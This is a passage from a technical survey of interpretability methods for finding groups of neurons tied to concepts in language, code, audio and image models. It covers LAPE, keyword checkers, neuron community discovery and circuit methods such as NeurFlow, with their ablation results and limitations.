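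Chinese was an exception because the new method found almost no neurons for it alone. Of the Chinese neurons it found, 93% belonged to groups that included another language, usually Japanese. Removing the neurons common to Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 for Chinese and 0.92 for Japanese. Tang and colleagues had also found that about a quarter of the neurons for the two languages overlapped, and both studies point to the characters that the languages share. Specificity measured this way always depends on which classes are included, so many of these neurons would have looked specific to Chinese if Japanese had not been among the seven languages.

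*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to English and eleven programming languages, many of them closely related. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a language's group of neurons usually raised perplexity more for that language than for the others, and the gap widened with larger groups. The gap was much less clear for C# and Java, which the model represents much like several other languages. In CodeLlama 7B, a model trained mainly on code, only the English neurons had a clearly separate effect. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model turns its internal state into particular tokens. Kargaran and colleagues warn that the results depend heavily on the two cut-offs.

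### Groups for sounds

LAPE needs only examples with class labels, so it works outside language. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026), in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, applied it to a transformer that had learned to fill in hidden parts of recordings, without any labels. The network has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. They used eight datasets of everyday sounds, speech and music, and defined the firing rate as the share of a class's clips that gave a positive activation. Their filter had three stages:

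1. Drop the 5% of neurons that fired least.
2. Keep the 1% with the lowest entropy, or 2% for the two datasets of everyday sounds, which have about 50 classes each.
3. For each class, keep neurons whose firing rate for the class is in the top 5%.

This gave an average of 102 neurons per class. Every class had a group in seven of the datasets, and 98% of classes had one in the eighth. A network of the same design, trained from the start to predict sound labels, averaged 55 neurons per class and covered 87% of classes. Its coverage was only 49% for speakers sorted by gender and nationality. Training without labels seems to give a network neurons for a wider range of distinctions. The absolute coverage is harder to interpret, because some neurons always have the lowest 1% of entropies, however weak their preferences. Kawamura and colleagues do not report a run with shuffled labels, which would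 show how many classes get a group by chance.

Many neurons belonged to several classes. In a music dataset, classical and jazz shared 26 neurons, more than other pairs of genres. In a dataset of acted emotions, anger and happiness shared 22, perhaps because people express both with agitated voices. The groups for female speakers overlapped across two speech datasets, as did those for male speakers. But the "train" group from one collection of everyday sounds overlapped more with the "wind" group from another than with that collection's "train" group, and "cough" overlapped more with "dog" than with "cough". As with the alphabets, the groups seem to reflect physical similarities between the inputs, which only sometimes match the class names.

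Kawamura and colleagues tested two of the shared sets by setting their neurons to zero and measuring how well a simple classifier could still use the network's output. Removing the 22 neurons shared by anger and happiness lowered accuracy on both emotions and barely changed the others, while removing 22 random neurons had smaller, scattered effects. This is evidence that the classifier needs the set to recognise anger and happiness, and that the set is fairly specific to that pair. In the music test, the classifier had recognised classical and jazz perfectly before any neurons were removed. Removing the 26 neurons shared by those genres mainly improved accuracy on country and pop, while random removal changed nothing. The 26 neurons clearly affected the classifier, but an improvement on two other genres doesn't show that it needed them to recognise classical or jazz.

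### Separating a construct from its keyword

A Python `for` loop always contains the word "for", so a neuron that fires on such loops may be responding only to the word. In *CSP-Atlas*, Wilam (2026) tried to separate responses to the concept from responses to the word across 106 Python concepts. Of these, 43 are constructs, such as loops, `if` statements and imports, each of which matches a type of node in the syntax tree Python builds when it reads a program. The other 63 are builtins, which are names Python provides by default, such as `print`, `len` and `int`.

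The model is an eight-layer transformer trained on Python. It belongs to a family of models whose weights are mostly zero, which makes their circuits smaller and easier to read, as Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. "Neuron" here means one of the 2,048 values that each MLP block adds to the residual stream, not a hidden unit. Each value combines fewer hidden units than usual, because each hidden unit in this model writes to only a few values.

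The method builds a group for each concept and then subtracts the neurons that the keyword alone can explain:

1. **Prompts.** For each of 1,276 pairs of a construct and a builtin, such as a `for` loop applied to a `range`, a program generates 50 valid snippets, or 63,800 in total. The snippets vary in their variable names, in the code around them and in whether they sit inside a function or class.
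2. **Binary masks.** The model reads each snippet, and Wilam records the activations at the last token. A neuron is active if its activation is further from zero than a threshold ε, in either direction. It enters the pair's mask if it is active in at least C% of the 50 snippets.
3. **Intersection.** The group for `for` contains only the neurons that appear in the masks for all the builtins paired with it. The group for `range` contains only those that appear in its masks for all the constructs.
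4. **Checker prompts.** For the 58 concepts with a testable keyword, 50 further snippets contain the keyword without the concept. The keyword appears in a string, a comment, a longer name, a dictionary key or a printed message. Two of the checkers for `break` are `x = 42 # break` and `breakdown_count = 5`.
5. **Comparison.** Neurons in the concept's group but not in the checker mask are "concept-only". Those in both are "shared", and those only in the checker mask are "token-only".

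Wilam repeated this with three values of ε and three of C. Constructs had a larger concept-only share than builtins at all nine settings. The highest shares came from layer 5 at the strictest setting, where ε was 0.5 and C was 80%:

| Type of concept | Concepts | Neurons in their groups | Concept-only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-statement constructs | 6 | 16 | 10 | 62.5% |
| Other constructs with keywords | 18 | 55 | 32 | 58.2% |
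| Builtins | 34 | 36 | 0 | 0% |

The single-statement constructs are `import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`, none of which needs an indented block after it.

These percentages are based on only about three neurons per construct and come from the most favourable layer. Across all layers, the mean concept-only share at the same setting was 9.8% for constructs and 0.3% for builtins. With the lowest ε and the same C, the layer 5 shares were 30.4% for the single-statement constructs, 9.0% for the others and 3.0% for builtins.

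The zero for builtins results partly from the method. Intersecting over every construct in which `print` appears removes whatever the model does with `print` in a particular setting and leaves mostly the response to the word, as Wilam acknowledges.

### What an intersection can show

All 106 groups contained neurons at all nine settings. Wilam argues that this shows dedicated circuitry for every concept, because intersecting random masks would have left nothing. If each of 2,048 neurons had an independent one-in-four chance of entering each mask, the expected number left after 20 masks would be about 0.000000002. But random masks are too easy a comparison, because a neuron that fires on all Python code enters every mask and survives every intersection. Thirty such neurons would give every concept a group of at least thirty without being dedicated to any of the concepts.

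The layer 5 results at the strictest setting look a little like this. The shared-neuron counts for the 58 concepts add up to 65: 6 for the six single-statement constructs, 23 for the other eighteen and 36 for the 34 builtins. That is close to one per concept, so one always-active neuron could account for 58 of the 65. This would fit the data without any circuitry for `print` or `len`, but it is only a possibility because the totals don't identify the neurons.

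The concept-only neurons are better evidence. Checker prompts are also Python, so a neuron that fires on all code fires on them too and counts as shared. However, each construct is compared only with its own keyword, not with other constructs, so a neuron that responds to the start of any indented block would be concept-only for `for`, `while` and `if`. Wilam's clustering suggests this kind of overlap. The six single-statement constructs had similar concept-only sets, and at layer 3 they formed one cluster when the 106 concepts were divided into four. Wilam concludes that the model organises constructs by their structure instead of their meaning, but the same result implies that some of the neurons are not specific to `break` or `import`. LAPE, by contrast, compares each class with the others but does not control for surface features such as the alphabet.

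The checkers also differ from the construct prompts in ways other than lacking the construct. For example, `{"break": True}` contains no loop and ends with a brace, and the ending may matter because Wilam recorded only the last token. A high consistency setting C can also inflate the concept-only share. At the lowest ε, raising C from 20% to 80% increased the mean share for constructs from 1.6% to 8.3%. This is probably because a neuron that responds to the keyword in strings and comments, but not in longer names, drops out of the checker mask when C is high and then counts as concept-only. At the highest ε, changing C made almost no difference, so C can't explain the 62.5%.

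Wilam did not switch off any neurons in this study and notes that some of the concept-only neurons may play no part in how the model processes the construct.

### Two languages and two larger models

A follow-up from July 2026, Wilam's *What, Where, and How*, applied the method to Python and Rust in two ordinary code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. It covered 58 Python concepts and 57 Rust concepts with testable keywords.

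Binary masks suit these models less well because few of their activations are close to zero. At the lowest ε the groups were trivially full, and at the middle value the concept-only shares were near zero, so Wilam used 0.5 throughout. Even then, every neuron that passed the threshold did so on all 50 variations of a prompt. Wilam takes this as a sign of stable concept detectors, but neurons that are always active would do the same. In Qwen's late layers the masks included nearly every neuron, which is hard to reconcile with detectors for particular concepts. Wilam's later *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) makes the related criticism that earlier neuron lists, including LAPE's, do not subtract a neuron's ordinary behaviour and use thresholds without a unit.

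The checkers still remove neurons that are active on everything. Largely the same concepts had high concept-only shares in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.638 for Python and 0.673 for Rust (1 would be the same order). For both languages, the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek, so a group's depth in one model is a poor guide to where to look in another.

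The mean share for Rust concepts was 2.9 times that for Python concepts in Qwen and 2.1 times in DeepSeek. Wilam attributes this to Rust's stricter syntax, which makes its constructs more distinctive. Python's single-statement constructs stood out only in Qwen, where their mean share was 31%, compared with 9% for other constructs. In DeepSeek, the mean shares were 14% and 15%.

Wilam also matched seven kinds of construct, such as loops and imports, across the two languages and measured how much of the smaller concept-only set in each pair also appeared in the larger. For loops, the overlap was 34% in Qwen and 53% in DeepSeek. All seven pairs passed a 10% cut-off in DeepSeek. In Qwen, all passed except function definitions, which overlapped by only 4%.

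In Qwen, nine terms related to Rust's type system, including `Copy`, `Iterator` and `Option`, had an average overlap of 0.535 at layer 14, compared with 0.112 for random sets of nine. The difference is large, but the significance test (p < 0.001) overstates the evidence because the clustering suggested which terms to test. Wilam did not detect the cluster in DeepSeek.

The follow-up adds the ablation missing from the first study, but only for Python in Qwen. Wilam set a construct's concept-only neurons in one layer to zero and measured the change in the log-probability of the target token. A construct passed if the log-probability fell more on its own prompts than on checker prompts, and if that difference was larger than the one produced by zeroing the same number of random neurons.

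| Construct | Neurons removed | Extra change on construct prompts | Same, random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| `import` | 72 | −0.054 | −0.007 |
| `try` | 473 | −0.053 | +0.066 |
| `while` | 299 | −0.051 | +0.042 |
| `assert` | 176 | −0.032 | +0.004 |
| function definition | 86 | −0.018 | −0.009 |
| `for` | 44 | −0.015 | −0.001 |
| `break` | 362 | −0.032 | −0.066 |

Wilam counts the first four as clear passes, the next two as marginal and `break` as a failure. The effects are small even for the clear passes. A change of −0.054 means the target's probability fell by about 5% more on `import` prompts than on the checkers. Each figure comes from the layer where the effect was largest. Constructs with fewer than about 20 concept-only neurons showed no measurable effect.

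A simple classifier using all of a layer's activations distinguished constructs from their checkers with at least 97.6% accuracy at every layer of Qwen. This held even for constructs whose small groups of neurons had no effect when removed, which suggests that much of the information is in activations too weak to pass the threshold.

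## Can neuron groups be found without naming the concepts first?

Researchers who use LAPE or binary masks decide in advance which classes or concepts to look for, so they can't discover a division that nobody thought to name. The named classes may also not match the network's own divisions, as the overlaps between the audio groups suggested. Researchers can instead group neurons by how they behave and work out afterwards what each group does. They must then choose what makes two neurons alike, such as firing on the same inputs or affecting the same outputs.

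### Clustering by activations or weights

*Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (Watanabe, 2018) grouped hidden neurons by how their activations correlated with the network's inputs and outputs. Nobody knows beforehand how many groups a network should have, so the method arranges the groups in a tree, with small groups nested inside larger ones.

Another approach uses only the weights. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) treated a network as a graph and divided it into clusters that were strongly connected inside and weakly connected to each other. Trained networks usually divided more cleanly than untrained ones, and often more cleanly than networks with the same weights shuffled within each layer. This is evidence that the connections are structured, but the clusters might not have different functions.

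Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested this in image classifiers in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They linked neurons by the size of the weights between them or by how strongly their activations correlated across images. They then clustered each network, split the clusters by layer, and compared each group with 19 random sets of as many neurons from the same layer.

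More groups than expected by chance ranked among the most damaging sets of neurons to remove, but removing a typical group did not always do more damage than removing a random set. Hod and colleagues scored each group as 2x / (x + μ), where x is the accuracy lost by removing the group and μ is the average loss for the random sets, so a score of 1 means no difference. Depending on the clustering method, the mean score was 1.06 to 1.21 in the classifier VGG-16 and 0.93 to 0.98 in ResNet18. The mean score is biased downwards when the damage varies a lot between groups. If half the groups did no damage and the other half did twice the random average, the mean damage would equal that of the random sets, but the mean score would be 0.67.

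The groups did not correspond to classes. Removing a group that served one class should hurt that class much more than others, but the gap between the most and least affected classes was rarely larger than for random sets of neurons. In VGG-16 it was usually smaller. The neurons in a group did seem to respond to shared visual features, because a single computer-generated image could usually excite a whole group more strongly than a random set.

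Neurons in a network can form groups that don't correspond to classes. In a toy experiment, Hod and colleagues trained networks on pictures of two digits side by side, labeled with the last digit of their sum. Almost all the clusters in the first layer responded mainly to one half of the picture. Searching for neurons that respond to the class "7" would have missed these clusters, since a 7 can come from 3 and 4, 8 and 9, or many other pairs.

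### Image concepts from shared pictures

In *NeuroCartography*, Park, Das and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons that people could recognise as concepts. They grouped neurons within each layer of InceptionV1 in two stages.

The first stage finds the 200 images, out of 1.2 million, that most activate each neuron. It measures the similarity of two neurons by the intersection over union of their image lists. To avoid comparing every pair, it uses a hashing technique that puts neurons with similar lists into the same bucket with high probability. The settings are permissive enough that two neurons with only 36 of their 200 images in common have about an 86% chance of sharing a bucket, according to the formula Park and colleagues give.

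Neurons for cars and roads can end up in one group because cars and roads appear in the same photographs. The second stage separates them by checking whether the neurons' activation maps overlap, that is, whether the neurons fire at the same places in a picture. It also separates neurons that detect curves at different angles, although a person might group them all as "curve".

One of the groups responded to watermarks, which can appear on a photograph of almost anything. Starting from the neurons can reveal concepts like this one, which few people would think to list for an image classifier.

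To test whether the groups made sense to people, Park and colleagues showed online workers example image patches for six neurons. Five neurons came from one group and the sixth was an intruder, and the workers picked the neurons that belonged together. They wrongly included the intruder 11.8% of the time, compared with 6.1% for groups the researchers had put together by hand. When all six neurons were chosen at random, the workers included a given neuron 30.6% of the time, so people see patterns in random sets fairly often. Park and colleagues didn't remove any groups from the network, so the study is evidence about what the neurons respond to but not about whether the network depends on them. Their method also can't divide a polysemantic neuron between the groups for its different concepts.

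### Neurons that rise and fall together

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, applied independent component analysis, a technique borrowed from brain imaging, to activations recorded as a model processed text. The technique treats the measured signals as mixtures of a smaller number of independent sources and tries to recover those sources. They then grouped the neurons that contributed most to each source. Their "neurons" are the output values of the MLP blocks, not the hidden units.

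GPT-2, a small language model, has 9,216 of these values. After further training to sort news stories by topic, it was 86.1% accurate. Removing one group of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 57.5%, while removing another group of 72 reduced it only to 84.7%. Removing a random 15% of the neurons reduced it to 84.9%. When Liu and colleagues decomposed the activations into 256 sources and kept only the 1,281 neurons in the resulting groups, accuracy was 86.0%. They did not report the accuracy with 1,281 randomly chosen neurons, so it's unclear how much the choice of neurons mattered.

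The groups whose removal damages the model may support general processing rather than particular concepts. In the larger model Qwen2.5-3B, removing ten groups cut the score to 2% or less on all seven tests, from grammar to question answering, and the model could no longer write coherent text.

The groups were also less consistent in larger models. Liu and colleagues extracted ten reference groups from a sample of texts and looked for similar ones in new texts, counting an intersection over union above 0.2 as a match. Across news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics and code, they found 2,716 matches in GPT-2 but only 19 in ChatGLM3-6B. They suggest that functions are divided more finely in larger models, so ten groups per text are too few.

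These methods mostly group neurons by when they fire, which is a poor guide to how they affect the output. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) clustered the neurons in each layer of small networks twice, once by how the neurons responded to inputs and once by how changes in their activations affected the output. Different measures of response produced similar clusters, as did different measures of effect, but the clusters based on response had little in common with those based on effect.

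### Neuron community discovery

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) groups neurons, meaning the hidden units of MLP blocks, by their effects. Arora and colleagues had traced circuits of neurons for tasks chosen in advance. Shilov and colleagues instead ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mainly educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and looked for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions.

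They begin with the model's most likely next token, ŷ, and score each neuron at the last token of the prompt:

score = | h × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation. The score estimates how much the log-probability of ŷ would change if the activation fell to zero. An activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3, for example, give a score of 0.6. Because of the absolute value, neurons that push against the token count as much as neurons that push for it.

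This takes less computation than integrated gradients but can miss a neuron whose effect has levelled off. Shilov and colleagues checked it against neurons in layer 18 that earlier work had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

For each prompt, the method keeps the five highest-scoring neurons in each of the first 30 layers, 150 in total. It leaves out the last two layers, where the scores were spread over more neurons. It then links two neurons in a graph if they often rank in the top five of their layers on the same prompts.

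Raw counts would mostly link neurons that appear on many prompts. If two unrelated neurons each appeared on one million of the ten million prompts, they would still appear together about 100,000 times by chance, so a count of 100,300 would be weak evidence of a link. Two neurons that each appear on 10,000 prompts would coincide only about 10 times by chance, so a count of 300 would be much stronger evidence. A z-score accounts for this difference by subtracting the expected count from the observed one and dividing by the typical size of chance variation. Under a simple model of chance, the z-score is about 1 for the common pair and about 92 for the rare pair. Shilov and colleagues keep pairs with a count of at least 5 and a z-score of at least 8, and use the z-score as the strength of the link.

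The Leiden algorithm then divides the graph into groups, or "communities". It adds up the strengths of the links inside each community and subtracts a penalty, γ, for every pair of neurons in it. Raising γ therefore breaks large communities into smaller, more tightly linked ones. Shilov and colleagues handle Watanabe's problem of choosing the right number of groups by running the algorithm at six values of γ, from 32 to 1,024, and pooling the results. They discard communities with more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 "always-on" neurons, which rank in the top five on more than 20% of prompts.

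### Three tests for a community

Each community must then pass three tests on new prompts. Shilov and colleagues choose some of the layers the community spans, set certain neurons in those layers to zero at the last token, and measure how much the model's prediction changes.

The measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next token. If p is the original distribution and q is the distribution after the intervention,

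KL = sum over all tokens of p × ln(p / q).

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that the model originally favoured. If the model was originally certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.2 means that the token's probability has fallen to 82%, and 0.7 means that it has fallen to 50%.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | KL required |
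|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | the community | at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | all except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | all except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The third test is included because some layers have little influence on some predictions. In such a layer, any community would pass the sufficiency test, since removing the other neurons would not harm the prediction.

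Sufficiency is local here because the attention blocks, the MLP blocks in other layers and all the processing at earlier tokens stay intact. A community that passes the sufficiency test can replace the other MLP neurons in the chosen layers at one position, but it can't produce the prediction alone.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

One community makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel sound after "an". The model's top prediction after "Diagnostic services play an" is "essential", but it changes to "crucial" when the community is removed.

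The community passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". To check whether prompts ending in "an" generally depend on the community, Shilov and colleagues randomly sampled 8,000 such prompts. Removing six of the community's neurons, one in each of six layers between layers 2 and 14, gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the researchers kept only those six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was just 0.053.

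Removing all the neurons in these layers except the four always-on ones gave a median of 3.15, which is less than the 4.99 from removing only the six. Without the six, some of the other neurons may push the model towards words that don't fit after "an". Removing the six made little difference on some prompts, including common expressions such as "to give you an example", which the model can presumably complete in another way.

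To see how the six work together, Shilov and colleagues tried keeping each of the 64 possible subsets, using 100 prompts where the community had passed the tests. They removed the other neurons in those layers, except the always-on ones, so that the removed neurons could not compensate.

| Community neurons kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| all six | 0.06 |
| any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
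| those in layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| all except those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| all except those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| none | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is the strongest, since it produces most of the effect on its own. But removing it from the full set barely matters, because the other five produce enough of the same effect. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A researcher who removed one neuron at a time would conclude that none of the six mattered, although together they are necessary and the Shapley value would give them credit.

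Other communities are less redundant. One with seven neurons copies a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" after a mention of the file "Delta.exe". Removing just one of these neurons, in layer 23, raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Communities therefore range from sets of partial substitutes to sets that depend on one neuron, and the group tests don't distinguish between them.

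### How many predictions the communities explain

On 10.3% of the new prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. Shilov and colleagues call these prompts "explained", meaning only that a small group of neurons accounts for what certain MLP layers contribute to the prediction. The share falls to 8.7% if the same community must pass across at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. Communities of at most 16 neurons explain 6.7% of prompts in at least one layer.

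Each prompt has many chances to pass, with different communities and choices of layers, so some passes are likely to be luck. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues used one million prompts to find communities in a separate run, then shuffled neurons between the successful ones. The shuffle preserved each community's size and layers and how often each neuron appeared. The shuffled communities explained 2.9% of prompts, compared with 9.9% for the real ones, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together. Some of the shuffled communities' success may come from individual neurons with strong effects, since every neuron in them came from a community that had worked.

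The same run compared ways of choosing the top five neurons. Choosing the most active neurons produced communities that explained 2.7% of prompts, slightly fewer than the shuffled communities did. Choosing by gradient alone gave 6.3%. As with Dai and colleagues' knowledge neurons, raw activation was a poor guide to which neurons the prediction depended on.

### Few of the communities concern topics

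Shilov and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to sort 5,281 communities by function. The communities all came from one value of γ (256), and each had passed the tests on at least ten prompts.

| Function | Share of communities | Share of the prompts they explain |
|---|---|---|
| Completing stock phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Holding down particular words | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Layout, punctuation and code syntax | 9.3% | 19.4% |
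| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Sub-word completion | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

A typical phrase community promotes "each" where the phrase "each other" fits. A typical suppression community has two neurons that make the word "fraction" less likely. When Shilov and colleagues removed them, the probability of "fractions" in one sentence rose from 21% to 74%.

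The topic communities, for subjects such as football or abstract algebra, come closest to the concept groups of earlier sections. There are about 475 of them, but they account for less than 0.2% of the test prompts. They are also groups for producing a topic's vocabulary, not for recognising the topic. The broad categories that people would probably list first seem to be a small part of what this method finds.

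Concepts may still have small groups of neurons that the method misses. It looks only at the last token of a prompt and at neurons that affect the next word, so it favours groups that help determine that word. A neuron that detects Barack Obama when the name appears, like the one Yona and colleagues found, could act many tokens earlier and never enter the graph. Shilov and colleagues give a similar example from arithmetic. In "2+5=", some neurons may detect the numbers where they appear, while others add them at the end, and the method can't connect the two.

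The researchers also warn that the functional labels may be wrong or too broad, and that frequent behaviours are easier to discover. The communities depend on which texts they use and on γ, so small groups might explain more than 10.3% of predictions under other choices.

Whether a community affects only one concept remains mostly untested. The "an" community passed almost exclusively on prompts ending in "an", but a prompt counts only if the community is both necessary and sufficient there. If removing the six neurons also damaged other predictions that depend on many more neurons, those prompts would fail the sufficiency test and not be counted. Leiden can also miss overlap between mechanisms, because at each value of γ it assigns a neuron to only one community, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms.

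A community is also a group rather than a circuit in the 2020 sense, because the links in the graph show how often two neurons matter on the same prompts, not how one affects the other. Shilov and colleagues expect some communities to contain neurons that carry out successive steps of a computation, and others to contain neurons that repeatedly push in the same direction. NeurFlow, a method for image classifiers, uses clustering as one step towards mapping the connections between groups.

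## How are groups in successive layers joined into a concept circuit?

If one layer of an image classifier has a "wheel" group and the next has a "car" group, the network may be using wheels to recognise cars, or the two groups may simply respond to the same photographs. To join them into a circuit, researchers need to measure how much the earlier group influences the later one.

Researchers can search for links between groups in successive layers in two directions. A backward search starts at a class output, such as the "bee" score, finds the neurons in the last hidden layer that contribute most to it, then repeats this layer by layer towards the image. A forward search starts with neurons that a particular image strongly activates and follows their effects through later layers. A backward search leaves out anything that doesn't influence the class, such as a flag in a picture of a scoreboard.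 A forward search can find the flag, but it may also return many neurons that have little to do with the prediction.

### Earlier ways of linking layers

Concept Relevance Propagation, which Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues developed in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), works backwards from a single prediction. It builds on an older method that divides the class score among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share among its own inputs, and so on. In the simplest version, each input's share is proportional to its contribution, so a neuron with a relevance of 8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1 would pass back 6 and 2. Concept Relevance Propagation keeps only the relevance that flows through chosen neurons, which shows what those neurons depend on.

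In VGG-16, for example, they labelled one neuron "animal on branch". For a picture of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, this neuron's relevance came partly from neurons for horizontal wood and colourful feathers. They illustrate each neuron with the images in which it was most relevant to a prediction, because the images that activate it most don't always show what the network uses it for. Each of these graphs explains one picture and links individual neurons.

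Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start from a few dozen images of a concept. For a neuron m in one layer and a neuron n in the next, they calculate

score = size of m's activation × gradient of n's activation with respect to m

and average the result over the images. They select a fixed number of neurons per layer, choosing those with the highest total scores with the selected neurons in the neighbouring layers. They sweep back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing. From 100 pictures of cars, the method recovered all four neurons of a circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand in InceptionV1, in which neurons for wheels, windows and car bodies feed a car detector. It also added other neurons that respond to cars.

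To test such circuits, Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on pictures that each combined two objects, with labels such as "tabby-pajama". They cut the "tabby" circuit by setting its neurons in one layer to zero while holding every neuron outside the circuit in the next layer at its normal value. This removes the zeroed neurons' influence on the circuit's neurons in the next layer but preserves their influence on the rest of that layer. Accuracy fell on classes that included a tabby and rose slightly on the others. Cutting the most active neurons instead did much less damage, and cutting random neurons or those with the largest weights did almost none.

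When the researchers cut the "sports car" circuit and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that included a loafer. This is good evidence that the circuit is specific to sports cars, because the network still recognised the loafer but could no longer identify the car. But the labels in this experiment were pairs of objects, so training favoured a separate representation of each object. Circuits for ordinary classes such as "bee" and "wasp" may overlap more.

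In *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis link directions instead of neurons because superposition allows one channel to carry several concepts. They divide images of a class into regions by clustering the network's activations, then cluster similar regions across images. The centre of each cluster is a concept. To link an earlier concept to a later one, they find the direction in the earlier layer that separates regions showing the earlier concept from random images. They then take the regions that show the later concept and check whether a small step in that direction would bring the later layer's activations closer to the later concept's centre. If it would for 40 of 50 regions, the link has a weight of 0.8. The weight doesn't depend on how much closer the activations get, so a tiny change towards the centre in every region would give a weight of 1.

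Kowal and colleagues found that suppressing a concept's direction reduced accuracy faster than suppressing a random direction. They also examined a tricycle that ResNet50, another image classifier, mislabelled as a rickshaw. The wheel and handlebars matched concepts from the "tricycle" graph, but in the last three of the four layers studied, the collapsible hood and the background matched "rickshaw" concepts. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) also builds circuits from learned features instead of individual neurons, with about 162 features per image on average. Because a direction can involve every neuron in a layer, finding one doesn't locate the concept in a small set of neurons that could be removed.

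### NeurFlow: backwards from a class

*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) builds circuits whose units are groups of neurons. It cuts images that the network assigns to one class, such as "bee", into about 2,500 overlapping patches of three sizes. It defines a neuron's concept as the 50 patches that activate that neuron most, so nobody has to supply a list of concepts. However, because all the patches come from images assigned to the same class, a neuron that fires for every striped insect would get 50 patches from "bee" images and could easily be mistaken for a bee detector.

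The next step is to find the neurons in the previous layer that determine each target neuron's concept. Cao and colleagues call these its "core concept neurons" and define them as the set whose removal changes the target's top 50 patches the most. In most of their experiments, the set has at most 16 neurons. A set's loss is the fraction of the original 50 patches that remain in the top 50 after the set is removed, so a lower loss means a more important set. If only 10 remain, the loss is 10 / 50 = 0.2.

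Nobody could test every set, since there are about 4 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 2,048. Cao and colleagues therefore score neurons one at a time with integrated gradients, using the target's activation as the output and zero as the baseline:

score = sum over the target's 50 patches of (neuron's activation × average gradient of the target's activation)

They keep the 16 neurons with the largest scores, ignoring the sign, so a neuron that inhibits the target can also qualify.

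For single neurons, the scores correlated above 0.6 with the change in the target's patches in every layer tested. The correlation was weaker for larger sets, as expected if neurons interact, because a set's score is the sum of its neurons' scores. The chosen sets nearly always had a lower loss than random sets of the same size, which Cao and colleagues take as a sign that the chosen sets are close to the best possible. That comparison is too easy because, if only a few neurons matter to each target, as they hypothesise, most random sets will miss them.

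A better comparison is to choose the neurons with the largest weights, as Olah and colleagues did. NeurFlow's average loss was lower than this method's by 0.082 in ResNet50 and by 0.013 in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). Out of 50 patches, that is an advantage of about four in ResNet50 and less than one in GoogLeNet.

NeurFlow starts with the output neuron for the class and finds its core neurons, then finds the core neurons of each of those, and continues back through the layers. It turns the resulting tree into a circuit of groups in four steps:

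1. **Split each neuron's patches.** A polysemantic neuron may have both petals and wings among its top 50 patches. NeurFlow clusters the patches according to how strongly they activate each neuron in the previous layer, which gives the neuron several "semantic groups" of patches.
2. **Weight the links.** For each semantic group, NeurFlow recalculates the core neurons' scores using only that group's patches, then divides each score by the sum of their absolute values. If three core neurons score 6, 3 and −1 on the petal patches, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1.
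3. **Group the neurons.** NeurFlow pools the semantic groups of all the core neurons in a layer and clusters the similar ones. The neurons whose patches fall in the same cluster form a neuron group.
4. **Link the groups.** The link between two groups is the sum of the weights between their members.

One neuron can therefore belong to several groups. The neuron that responds to petals and wings could join a "petal" group through some of its patches and a "wing" group through others. NeuroCartography and the Leiden algorithm, by contrast, each put a neuron in only one group at a time.

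The procedure considers only divisions into two or more clusters, so it would split even a neuron with a single meaning. A split therefore isn't itself evidence that a neuron is polysemantic. Summing the weights can give a large group a strong link just because it has many members. It can also hide a connection made up of excitation and inhibition, because positive and negative weights can cancel.

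### Removing the core neurons, and the petals in "bee"

Cao and colleagues tested the core neurons of 50 randomly chosen classes in ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. In the masking test they set the core neurons to zero, and in the retaining test they set all the other neurons to zero. They ran both tests on one layer at a time and on every layer from the classifier back to a chosen depth. As a control, they masked or retained the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

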